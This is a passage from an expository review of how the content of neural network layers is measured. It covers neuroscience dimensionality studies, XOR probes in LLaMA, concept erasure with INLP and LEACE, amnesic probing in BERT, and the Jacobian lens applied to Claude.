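In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared regions of the mouse cortex by the share of dichotomies above a threshold, using recordings of about 14,000 neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Four yes-or-no variables, such as the side on which the image appeared and whether the mouse was moving its whiskers, defined 16 conditions. In every region analysed, more than 90% of the sampled dichotomies were above the threshold.

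Regions can still differ in how many conditions they distinguish. Before testing dichotomies, Posani and colleagues merged conditions that a classifier could not tell apart, leaving 5 to 16 conditions per region. There are 15 ways to divide 5 conditions into two groups and 32,767 ways to divide 16. A region can therefore score above 90% while distinguishing few conditions.

But merging does not guarantee a high score. If the conditions lie along a line, a classifier can tell every pair apart but can separate only a few of the groupings. So the result shows that the conditions each region distinguishes are not arranged so restrictively. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Its new title, given in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, replaces "always high-dimensional" with "highly separable". The new phrase seems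 a better description of what the score measures.

### Generalising to new conditions

A layer that separates every grouping may not represent any of them in a way that carries over to new conditions. *Cross-condition generalisation* tests for this by training a probe on some conditions and testing it on others. For example, a researcher could train a tense probe only on statements and test it only on questions, whereas an ordinary held-out test would use new statements. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on new combinations of features follow the same idea.

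A small model shows how this relates to the readability of XORs. Let a and b be two variables that are each +1 or −1, and let the activation vector be

h = (a, b, δab) + noise.

The product ab is −1 when exactly one of the variables is +1, so the third coordinate stores their XOR with strength δ. Now train a probe for a only on inputs with b = +1. The two class averages are (1, 1, δ) and (−1, 1, −δ), so the probe reads along the direction (1, 0, δ). On new inputs with b = −1, its average score is

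a(1 − δ²).

If δ is 0, the probe for *a* generalises perfectly, but no linear probe can read the XOR. If δ is 1, the probe for *a* has an average score of zero on the new inputs, so it does no better than chance. If δ is above 1, it gets most of the new inputs wrong. But with δ = 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a linear probe reads the XOR with 99.9% accuracy, and the probe for *a* still works almost perfectly on the new inputs. A layer can thus do well on both measures if it stores XORs more weakly than the variables.

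Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured both in monkeys. Each of four images required the monkey to release a button or keep holding it, and led to a reward or no reward. The rules for all four images switched from time to time without warning. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and from two parts of the prefrontal cortex.

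After an image appeared, the mean accuracy over the 35 dichotomies was 0.88 or 0.89 in all three areas. Ideal classifiers would score about the same on a noiseless cube, so this mean alone does not show that most groupings are separable. Bernardi and colleagues therefore simulated noisy box-shaped arrangements that matched the cross-condition generalisation of the three main variables. The mean accuracy was well above every simulated arrangement's in the recordings.

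In one part of the prefrontal cortex, a classifier could read the context with about 90% accuracy during this period, but its cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In another part, shortly before the image appeared, context was similarly easy to read and generalisation was about 80%. Context would add the same amount to a decodability count in both cases.

They found the same contrast in a small artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. Linear classifiers could read all 35 dichotomies of the digits from its last hidden layer, with a mean accuracy of 96%. Only the two dichotomies that the network was trained on generalised across digits significantly better than in a random arrangement. A linear classifier could therefore separate {1, 2, 5, 8} from {3, 4, 6, 7}, for example, although the network was not trained on that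 grouping.

It is less clear whether generalisation predicts behaviour better than ordinary accuracy does. When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalisation for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the area, which was statistically significant. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not. But the measurement of ordinary accuracy was about three times as noisy, so the two drops may be about the same size.

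*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) gives somewhat better evidence of a link to behaviour. Two monkeys performed equally well on a task in which a cue signalled whether to repeat their previous choice or switch. Classifiers could read most of the 35 dichotomies in both animals. While the cue was visible, classifiers for its shape generalised across conditions in one monkey, and classifiers for the rule it signalled generalised in the other. The researchers then went back to the behavioural data and found matching differences in the monkeys' reaction times. With only two animals, though, the match could be a coincidence.

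### A score that falls during learning

More training does not necessarily make more groupings readable. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys starting with their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two determined whether they received a reward. The shape's width also varied but did not affect the reward. These three variables again gave eight conditions and 35 dichotomies.

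The mean accuracy over the 35 dichotomies fell as the monkeys learned. Colour, shape and width became harder to read, while the XOR stayed about as readable as before and generalised better across the other variables. The number of readable properties could thus fall because the neurons had come to represent mainly the XOR, which the task depended on.

The better generalisation might only have reflected the expectation of a reward, so Wójcik and colleagues added a second pair of colours that followed the same rules. Before the shape appeared, the monkeys could know which rule the colour signalled but not whether a reward was coming. A classifier could read the rule about equally well early and late in learning, but a classifier trained on one pair of colours and tested on the other did better late in learning. The electrodes moved between sessions, so these comparisons are between different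 samples of neurons.

The decline seems to conflict with the 2013 study, in which high scores accompanied correct answers. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys saw the whole task from the start and needed only one rule, whereas many earlier experiments taught tasks in parts or kept changing which information mattered. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports a change in the other direction, with high-frequency stimulation raising the dimensionality of cortical activity and lowering cross-condition generalisation.

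### Manifold capacity

Shattering dimensionality measures how many groupings a classifier can separate in a layer of fixed width. Chou and colleagues compare layers of different widths using manifold capacity, which is P/d, where P is the number of classes and d is the number of dimensions needed for a hyperplane to separate half of the random labellings of those classes.

A simple argument shows how much the capacity falls when each class is a large cloud of activation vectors instead of a single point. Suppose each cloud spreads very far along D directions of its own. A hyperplane can keep a whole cloud on one side only if its weights are at right angles to all D directions. With P clouds, this uses up PD dimensions and leaves d − PD for separating the centres. By Cover's theorem, half of the labellings are separable when P = 2(d − PD), so

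P/d = 2/(1 + 2D).

A layer of width 4,096 could therefore separate typical random labellings of about 8,200 points, but only about 390 classes if each class extends without limit along ten directions. Real classes have limited spread, so the capacity for them lies between these two extremes. A network can raise this capacity by reducing the variation within each class, even if its width and the number of classes stay the same.

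The same reasoning extends to continuous variables. Each class gets a random number instead of a random group, and a linear readout has to reproduce that number. For single points, an exact readout needs one dimension per number, so the capacity is 1 rather than 2. For large clouds, the capacity is 1/(1 + D). Both capacities are higher if the readout is allowed some error.

Capacity describes random groupings of the inputs, so a low capacity could be appropriate for a layer devoted to one important property, as the monkeys' learning suggests.

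### Exclusive-ors in LLaMA-2-13B

In 2024, an interpretability researcher tested arbitrary groupings in a language model. Another researcher had suggested that when a model represents two features linearly, it often also represents their XOR linearly, even when there is no obvious reason to compute it. The first researcher thought this was absurd and expected to refute it.

The inputs were statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. Each statement began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". The activation vectors came from the residual stream at layer 14, at the final full stop. Linear probes were trained on these vectors to classify the statements by whether they began with "Alice", whether they contained "not", whether they were true, and the XORs of these features.

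The XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. The most surprising case was "Alice" XOR "not", because it is hard to see why a model would need to compute whether exactly one of the two words is present. By contrast, "not" XOR "true" has a natural meaning, since it holds exactly when the named city is in the named country, which a model has to compute to classify the statement as true or false.

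The right baseline for an XOR score is 75%, not 50%. If a layer represents both features, a probe can predict that the XOR is true whenever at least one feature is present. This is wrong for only one of the four combinations, when both are present. The probes on LLaMA clearly beat that baseline. In another check, the experimenter split the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average vector from the vectors in that group. Linear probes could then no longer read "not" itself, but they could still read its XOR with "Alice".

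The experimenter also repeated the test after shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", since each word still had its own consistent vector, but they could read the XOR no better than the 75% baseline. This suggests the XOR's readability is not simply a side effect of passing two features through many random layers.

### Weaker results and a flaw in the data

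Other attempts were less successful. One researcher used a different model and combined "Alice" or "Bob" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but read the XOR of the two with at most 75%. If the sentiment probe was right 90% of the time, predicting that at least one feature was present would already score about 70% on the XOR, so there is little sign that the model represents the XOR separately. In another test, on Pythia-70M, probes read an XOR with more than 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point during training.

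Othello provides an even clearer exception. Linear probes read a disc's colour poorly at every layer, although colour is the XOR of the disc's ownership and whose turn it is. Linear probes read ownership almost perfectly, and the network can presumably tell whose turn it is because the players usually alternate. So trained transformers do not always make XORs linearly readable, even when they represent both parts.

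In the LLaMA experiment, some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which should not happen if the labels are merely unpredictable. A commenter noticed this, and the discussion traced it to how the data was split. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true statements and three false ones go into the training set, a probe may learn that "India" indicates truth. It would then misclassify the two statements in the test set, which are both false.

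Pairs of statements could have made this worse, because the data contained both a statement and its negation, with opposite truth values, and a random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that memorises the city's name would tend to give the wrong answer on the test statement. Keeping each pair in the same set would avoid this, and drawing fresh statements for the test set would remove the other dependence too.

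This flaw doesn't explain the accurate XOR probes on the trained network. The experimenter repeated the test with 10,000 inputs that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and the scores far below chance did not recur. However, the original probes had only about 2,400 training examples for 5,120 dimensions. The failure to find an XOR in the shuffled network is therefore less conclusive, because a probe trained on so few examples can miss a weakly represented property.

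### How far a count could grow

If every pair of readable features had a readable XOR, a count of properties could become very large. N features have N(N − 1)/2 pairwise XORs and 2^N − 1 parities in all, including the features themselves. For 100 features, that is 4,950 pairwise XORs and more than 10³⁰ parities.

A layer's width limits this growth, at least for features that vary freely. Their parities are all linearly independent, so reading every value exactly takes one dimension per parity. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would have room for 100 features and all their pairwise XORs, or for all the parities of only 12 features. If the probes only have to classify each parity correctly, a 2002 theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that N features need about 2^(N/2) dimensions, which allows at most 24 features in this model.

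Even pairwise XORs could dominate a count. Adding the XOR of every pair to a list of 100 readable features would bring it to 5,050 properties, 98% of them XORs. It would make more sense to report the XORs separately, together with how well the probes for the original features generalise.

### Why the probes succeed

One explanation is that XORs are useful. Early layers of a network may lack the information to determine which combinations will matter, so they could compute many and later layers could use the relevant ones. This is plausible for "not", which changes the meaning of whatever it applies to, but less so for "true" XOR "banana". If usefulness were the main reason, useless XORs should become rarer in networks trained to be compact.

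The experimenter leaned towards a different explanation, in which a probe combines many other features that the model computes for its own purposes. If some of them respond mainly when two features occur together, the probe can use them to build the XOR, because for features that are 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

But for unrelated features such as "Alice" and "not", it would be surprising to find enough of these signals to reach nearly perfect accuracy.

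Interference seems a more likely explanation to me because it doesn't require a feature devoted to the combination. For example, an attention head has a fixed amount of attention to split among tokens. If the same head carries information about both "Alice" and "not", it may pass on less about "Alice" when "not" is present. The vector for "Alice" then differs slightly depending on "not", and if the difference is consistent, it can be enough for a probe to read the XOR.

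Random networks give mixed evidence for accidental XORs. In a small simulation with ten random layers, XORs were readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Hänni and colleagues later proved that a wide enough random layer can make conjunctions of sparse features linearly readable. By the formula above, the XORs of those features are then readable too. The shuffled LLaMA result therefore suggests that training made XORs stronger in that model, but it doesn't rule out accidental XORs in general.

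Interference could also explain why the results differ between datasets. Suppose δ is 0.05 in the model above. If the sentences follow a fixed template and the noise is 0.02, a probe along the XOR direction is right 99% of the time. If the text is more varied and the noise is 0.2, the probe is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than predicting "at least one", even though both original features remain almost perfectly readable. The city statements were all built from a template, but the Amazon reviews were not. Testing both kinds of text on the same model would show whether this matters.

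The LLaMA data suggest that the XOR was weaker than the original features. "Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third largest directions of variation in the activation vectors, while their XOR became visible only beyond the sixth. This fits another result from the experiment, in which a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" also worked on those beginning with "Bob". Under the model above, the probe would have performed at chance if the XOR of "Alice" and truth had been as strong as truth itself.

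A truth probe trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to statements that contained it. The XOR of truth and negation is whether the city and country match, which the model is likely to represent strongly. Testing a probe across different values of another feature can therefore reveal a strong XOR that affects the probe, even if nobody listed that XOR as a property.

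## Intervention experiments: which readable properties are separate and used

A probe for one property can succeed by reading another that usually occurs with it. Even if the layer encodes the intended property, later layers may not use it. Researchers can test for both problems by removing one property from the activation vectors, then checking whether probes can still read the others and whether the network's behavior changes.

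### Erasing a property round by round

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project out the probe's direction. If its weights w have length 1, this means replacing every activation vector h with h − (w·h)w, which gives every input the same score.
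3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and project out its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

For a property with k > 2 values, each round can remove up to k directions, one for each set of weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear probe for gender on GloVe word vectors and removed the direction it used. Before any removal, a linear probe perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. A probe with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which means that much of the information remained in a form linear probes could not read. They concluded that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions.

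### Erasing it in one step

Removing one direction is enough to stop linear probes from reading a property with two values. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. This holds for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most probes.

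One half of the proof shows that, under a convex loss, a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if all classes have the same average vector. The probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. This score is the same for every class, so guessing it every time does at least as well as the probe.

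For a two-valued property, let μ be the average activation vector, Σ the covariance matrix and δ the difference between the two class averages. LEACE replaces h with

h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE uses the score of a least-squares probe to set how much to subtract from each vector, and it subtracts along the line that joins the class averages. INLP subtracts along the probe's weights, which usually point in a somewhat different direction, so part of the difference between the averages remains and the next probe finds it. Of all linear edits (with an offset) that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

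*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on class averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The projection also changed the similarities between other words less than INLP did.

### What the number of removed directions means

The number of directions that INLP removes is a poor measure of how much of a layer a property occupies, because it depends on the type of probe, the number of labels, the stopping rule and the amount of data. In the earlier noise model of small datasets, with a width of 4,096, a direction estimated from 1,000 examples is so noisy that projecting it out only lowers the best possible accuracy from 95% to 90%. INLP would then need more rounds, even though the property occupies only one direction. LEACE has the same problem when it estimates the class averages from too few examples.

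With enough data, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions for a property with k values. It therefore removes one direction for every yes-or-no property, however important the property is to the network. The number of directions removed is more informative for properties with many values, since it shows how many dimensions the class averages span. For the ten digits, LEACE would remove one direction if the averages lay on a line and two if they lay on a circle.

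### Two correlated properties

Erasing one property and retesting another can show whether a layer stores them separately. Suppose a is +1 if a sentence's main verb is in the past tense and −1 otherwise, and b is +1 if the sentence mentions a past date and −1 otherwise. Each is +1 in half of the sentences, and they agree in 90%. One layer stores both properties, with activation vector (a, b), while another stores only tense, with activation vector (a, 0). At a 90% accuracy threshold, the decodability count is two for both layers, because a probe on the second layer can predict b from a.

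If we erase tense from the first layer with INLP, the first probe reads the first coordinate, and projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, b). A new probe can still guess tense from the date with 90% accuracy, so INLP continues and removes b as well.

LEACE handles this layer better. The average vector is (1, 0.8) for past-tense sentences and (−1, −0.8) for the rest, so LEACE subtracts a·(1, 0.8) and leaves (0, b − 0.8a). The second coordinate is ±0.2 when the properties agree and ±1.8 when they don't, and its sign always matches b.

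| | Layer stores both | Layer stores only tense |
|---|---|---|
| Date accuracy at first | 100% | 90% |
| After INLP erases tense | 50% | 50% |
| After LEACE erases tense | 100% | 50% |
| Separate properties, by INLP | 1 | 1 |
| Separate properties, by LEACE | 2 | 1 |

LEACE gives the right count here only because there is no noise. If each coordinate had noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, probes would still read both properties almost perfectly from the first layer. But after LEACE erased tense, date accuracy would fall to about 80%, because most sentences would be only 0.2 from the boundary. The date would then fail the threshold even though it has its own coordinate.

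"Erased" also has a narrow meaning. In the example without noise, the sign of b − 0.8a still matches *tense* in 90% of sentences, so a cut-off at zero would classify tense well. Training a probe with a convex loss doesn't produce this cut-off, because the other 10% of sentences lie nine times as far from zero on the wrong side. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class averages do not, in general, force AUROC down to chance, and in this example it is 0.81. No method could remove all information about tense while leaving the date readable, since anyone who can read the date can use it to guess the tense.

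Balancing the data is a simpler solution where possible. With equal numbers of all four combinations, a probe on the second layer would predict the date with only 50% accuracy before any erasure, and INLP would leave the date intact in the first layer. But some pairs of properties can't be balanced because one determines the other, as in arithmetic.

For a longer list of properties, a researcher could erase one readable property, retrain the remaining probes, erase another property that still passes, and repeat until none does. The number of erasures is the number of separate properties. Fifty cut-offs on a single stored number would count as one property, because erasing one cut-off removes the only direction the others use.

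The order in which properties are erased can change the count. If a layer stores only the product of two units digits, erasing the product also removes the last digit and the carry, so the count is one. Erasing the carry first could leave the product and the last digit readable, which could raise the count to three. Trying several orders and reporting the lowest count would reduce this overcounting.

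### Amnesic probing

A property can be readable and separate without affecting what the network does. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in BERT by erasing properties with INLP and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They edited the final activation vectors, just before BERT turns them into predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

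BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
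| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read the start and end of phrases well, but erasing either property did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean that later parts of the network use a property. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure, though six is too few to establish much in general.

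The number of removed directions is a more obvious predictor, since ranking the properties by it gives the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy BERT lost. It doesn't explain everything, because removing 264 random directions as a control did far less damage than erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags. For grammatical relations, however, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 dimensions would ruin the model.

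In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags, which suggests the labels could make up for what INLP had removed. Accuracy reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had probably removed other information too.

In the experiments above, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, its accuracy was 57%. Erasing the 12 tags lowered it to 33%, compared with 55% after random removal. The drop was much larger for determiners such as "the" (from 82% to 17%) than for nouns (from 43% to 34%).

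They also erased properties at earlier layers. When the words were visible, later layers could largely rebuild part of speech after it was erased from any of the first seven layers, presumably using nonlinear traces and the surrounding words. Erasing part of speech affected word prediction most at layer 11. Probes could read it with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, and their accuracy across layers would not have singled out layer 11.

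### Damage to correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) objected in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can damage properties the network uses while erasing one it doesn't. They proved that a probe may rely partly on a correlated property even when the intended property is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated property also separates the training examples closest to the boundary, because using both properties lets the probe leave a wider gap between the classes.

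In the two-coordinate example, suppose a later step in the network uses only b, while the probe for a has weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the second coordinate from b to 0.8b − 0.4a, so the later step now depends on a. Any resulting drop in performance would look like evidence that the network had been using a. Further rounds of projection can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can shrink the whole vector to zero.

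Kumar, Tan and Sharma found the same problem in experiments on four datasets. INLP destroyed more task information as the correlation between the erased property and the model's task increased, until the model performed no better than chance.

One reply was to remove fewer directions. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the tags readable above chance, while LEACE removed 17. LEACE erasure had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP's largest effect was at layer 6. The layer where a property seems most important can therefore depend on the erasure method, although Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random removal.

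Because LEACE does less damage, researchers can also apply it at every layer of a network in turn. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older one-step method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made part of speech look much more important. The result for Pythia 6.9B is harder to interpret because its loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a model that bad, so the edits may have produced activation vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

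A different reply, in *Shielded Representations* (2023), uses the gradients of nonlinear probes to edit the vectors without reducing their number of dimensions.

LEACE avoids unnecessary removal, but it only partly solves the problem of correlated properties. In the tense example, it reduced the date signal from 1 to 0.2 in most sentences, so a later step that needed the date might fail. A large effect after erasure could therefore come from losing either the erased property or a correlated one. A negligible effect is easier to interpret, because accidental damage would normally make a property look *more* important. The phrase-boundary result is therefore fairly safe from this objection, at least for the linearly readable information in BERT's final layer.

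### Tracing a probe's score in Gemma-2-2B

Researchers can look for the earlier computations that made a property readable, instead of erasing the property from the layer where a probe reads it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which approximates the network's feed-forward steps with many sparsely active features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed most to the probe's score and which contributed most to the next token. They then removed either the features found in only one of the two traces or those found in both.

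Each cell gives the average probe score after removal, followed by the share of prompts for which the most likely next token changed:

| Property (layer) | Original score | Probe features only | Token features only | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
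| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Palit and colleagues' conclusion that the network represents these properties and chooses its next token through separate mechanisms. The features in the first group were selected for having little influence on the next token, so removing them would be expected to change that token only rarely. The experiment also lacked a control that removed a similar number of random features. Removing the shared features affected both the scores and the tokens, especially for truthfulness. A toxic passage could also influence the reply many tokens later, which a test of one token would miss.

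The traces are more convincing as a check on what the probes read. Two features in the first layer strongly affected the toxicity score, one responding to expletives and slurs and the other to insults about intelligence. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review.

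The study also distinguishes the layers that build a property from those that only carry it. Probes could read toxicity from early layers, but the average score for toxic text rose most steeply at layer 22. A count of readable properties at each layer would therefore include toxicity long before layer 22.

It is less clear whether the four properties are separate from one another. Palit and colleagues report that their probe directions are almost orthogonal, but they measured this after a procedure that makes the directions orthogonal. The features traced for truthfulness and reasoning overlapped by less than 7%, but traces for a single property also differed greatly from prompt to prompt. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that two properties are distinct. On Llama-3.2-1B, the main removal results were similar except for truthfulness, which the probe could barely read even before removal.

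### Directions that read well and directions that steer

Steering adds a probe's direction to the activations to test whether that direction can change the output. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Directions computed as the difference between class averages detected the concepts about as well as directions trained to change the model's output. When used for steering, the class-average directions scored 0.24 and the trained directions 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 2 that also reflects fluency and following instructions. Prompting the model scored 0.89. Directions that detect a concept equally well can therefore have quite different effects on the output.

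Steering can also test whether two properties are separate. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) edited features in networks that process recordings of brain activity and used fixed probes to measure what changed. They could alter some clinical concepts with little effect on others. The patient's age and signs of disease were both readable but entangled, so suppressing either one also affected the other. A count of readable properties would include both.

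### Capacity counted by effects on behaviour

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed asking how many features a layer of a given width can hold if a feature counts only when changing it affects behaviour. Part of their motivation was a finding that a small share of the variance in concept vectors accounted for much of their effect on a model's output. They pose this as an open problem and don't offer a bound. A definition would first have to specify:

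- **The candidate features**, and when two of them count as the same one.
- **The permitted interventions**, such as erasing a feature or adding a fixed amount of it.
- **The required effect**, including which behaviour must change and by how much.
- **The behaviour that must stay the same**, and how much change in it is acceptable.

The count could be infinite without a rule for when two features are the same. If adding a vector v changes the output, then adding 1.01v or a slightly rotated v will usually change it too. Fixing the length of the vectors rules out 1.01v but not the rotated v. One possible rule is to count two features as one if erasing either removes the effect of the other.

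The definition should also say whether researchers intervene on features one at a time. If a layer holds two copies of a property and later steps can use either, erasing one copy doesn't change the output, so testing each copy separately would give a count of zero for a property that the network needs. Conversely, features that pass the test individually may interfere when researchers change several together, much as probes that are accurate individually can fail at joint decoding.

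The amnesic probing results show how much the count could depend on the size of effect required. Probes read all six properties better than guessing. Four count if erasing a property must lower word accuracy by at least 5 points more than random removal does. At 10 points, only the two part-of-speech properties count, and they are arguably one property, since the 12-tag set is a coarser version of the 45-tag set.

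## Measures of a layer's content that train no probes

Counting properties with probes requires labels, either from a list of named properties or from arbitrary groupings of the inputs. Several other measures of a layer's content use no labels and tend to give much smaller numbers than probe counts, such as 25 active items in one large language model or 20 dimensions in several smaller ones.

### The Jacobian lens

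In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to list the words that an activation vector makes a language model more likely to say, either next or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call it the Jacobian lens, and it works as follows:

1. Run a text through the model and pick an activation vector h at one layer. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its d numbers would change each number in the vectors near the end of the network, at the same token and all later ones. This d × d table of rates of change is a Jacobian matrix.
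2. Average these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix J for the layer.
3. To read an activation vector h, compute Jh. This estimates the effect that h usually has on the end of the network.
4. Apply the model's own output step to Jh, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

For example, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

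Apart from a rescaling, a token's score is a weighted sum of the activations, like the score of a linear probe. The weights form the token's *lens vector*. They come from the network's rates of change, so they require no labeled examples.

A vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so enough lens vectors can add up to almost any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of weighted sums of only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

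### About 25 active vectors

*Occupancy* measures how much of the J-space is in use. An algorithm rebuilds an activation vector from lens vectors, adding one at a time and choosing the one that best matches what is still missing. It then does the same with an equally large set of random directions. Occupancy is the number of lens vectors added before the next one improves the reconstruction less than the next random direction does.

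The random control is necessary because a large enough set of random directions always contains some that partly align with an activation vector by chance. In a layer of width 4,096, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would together account for about 8% of the vector's squared length.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers, then rises and levels off at a median of about 25 lens vectors. That many vectors never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what the random directions explain.

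A part of the activations that holds little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues took activation vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space, with a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item using either the J-space part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the remainder.

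The 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says the J-space holds "a few dozen concepts at a time", but the paper itself warns that several lens vectors may together represent one broader concept. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also suggest that redundant words may inflate the figure. The study was inspired by a neuroscientific theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised processes. The commentary points out that most estimates put the capacity of human working memory at only three or four items.

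### How many unrelated words fit

Gurnee and colleagues also tested capacity with lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word from the list as present if it was among the top 25 lens tokens at any layer between 38% and 92% of the network's depth. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at each comma, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

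Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the first few words of a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present, including those the model had not reached yet, so the lens was showing the category more than a memory of individual words. When a list of animals continued with colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

The model can remember more than six words despite this limit, because attention can still retrieve earlier words from their own positions. The limit seems to depend on the task. When the model was told to think about two concepts while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared together.

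The number of words present depends on how high a word has to rank and on how many layers the researchers search. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) counts only words in the top five and reports averages of 2.1 words for Pythia-2.8B and 0.7 for the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. These averages are not comparable with Claude's six. The paper also studies Mamba models, which carry a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. In Mamba-1's memory, it reports 0.3 words when a sample of the layers is searched and 7.5 when 63 of the 64 are. Searching more layers gives each word more chances to rank high enough, just as it gives each property more chances to pass when a probe count uses the property's best layer.

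### What near-zero occupancy means

Linear probes read a word's identity and inflection well from the earliest layers of many models, so near-zero occupancy probably doesn't mean that Claude's early layers hold little information. Gurnee and colleagues think that these layers may hold nothing that is ready to be put into words, or that the lens may fail there. It might fail because it relates each layer to the end of the network, and the early layers are farthest from it. The lens vectors in those layers also lie within a small part of the available space, which could make concepts hard to tell apart.

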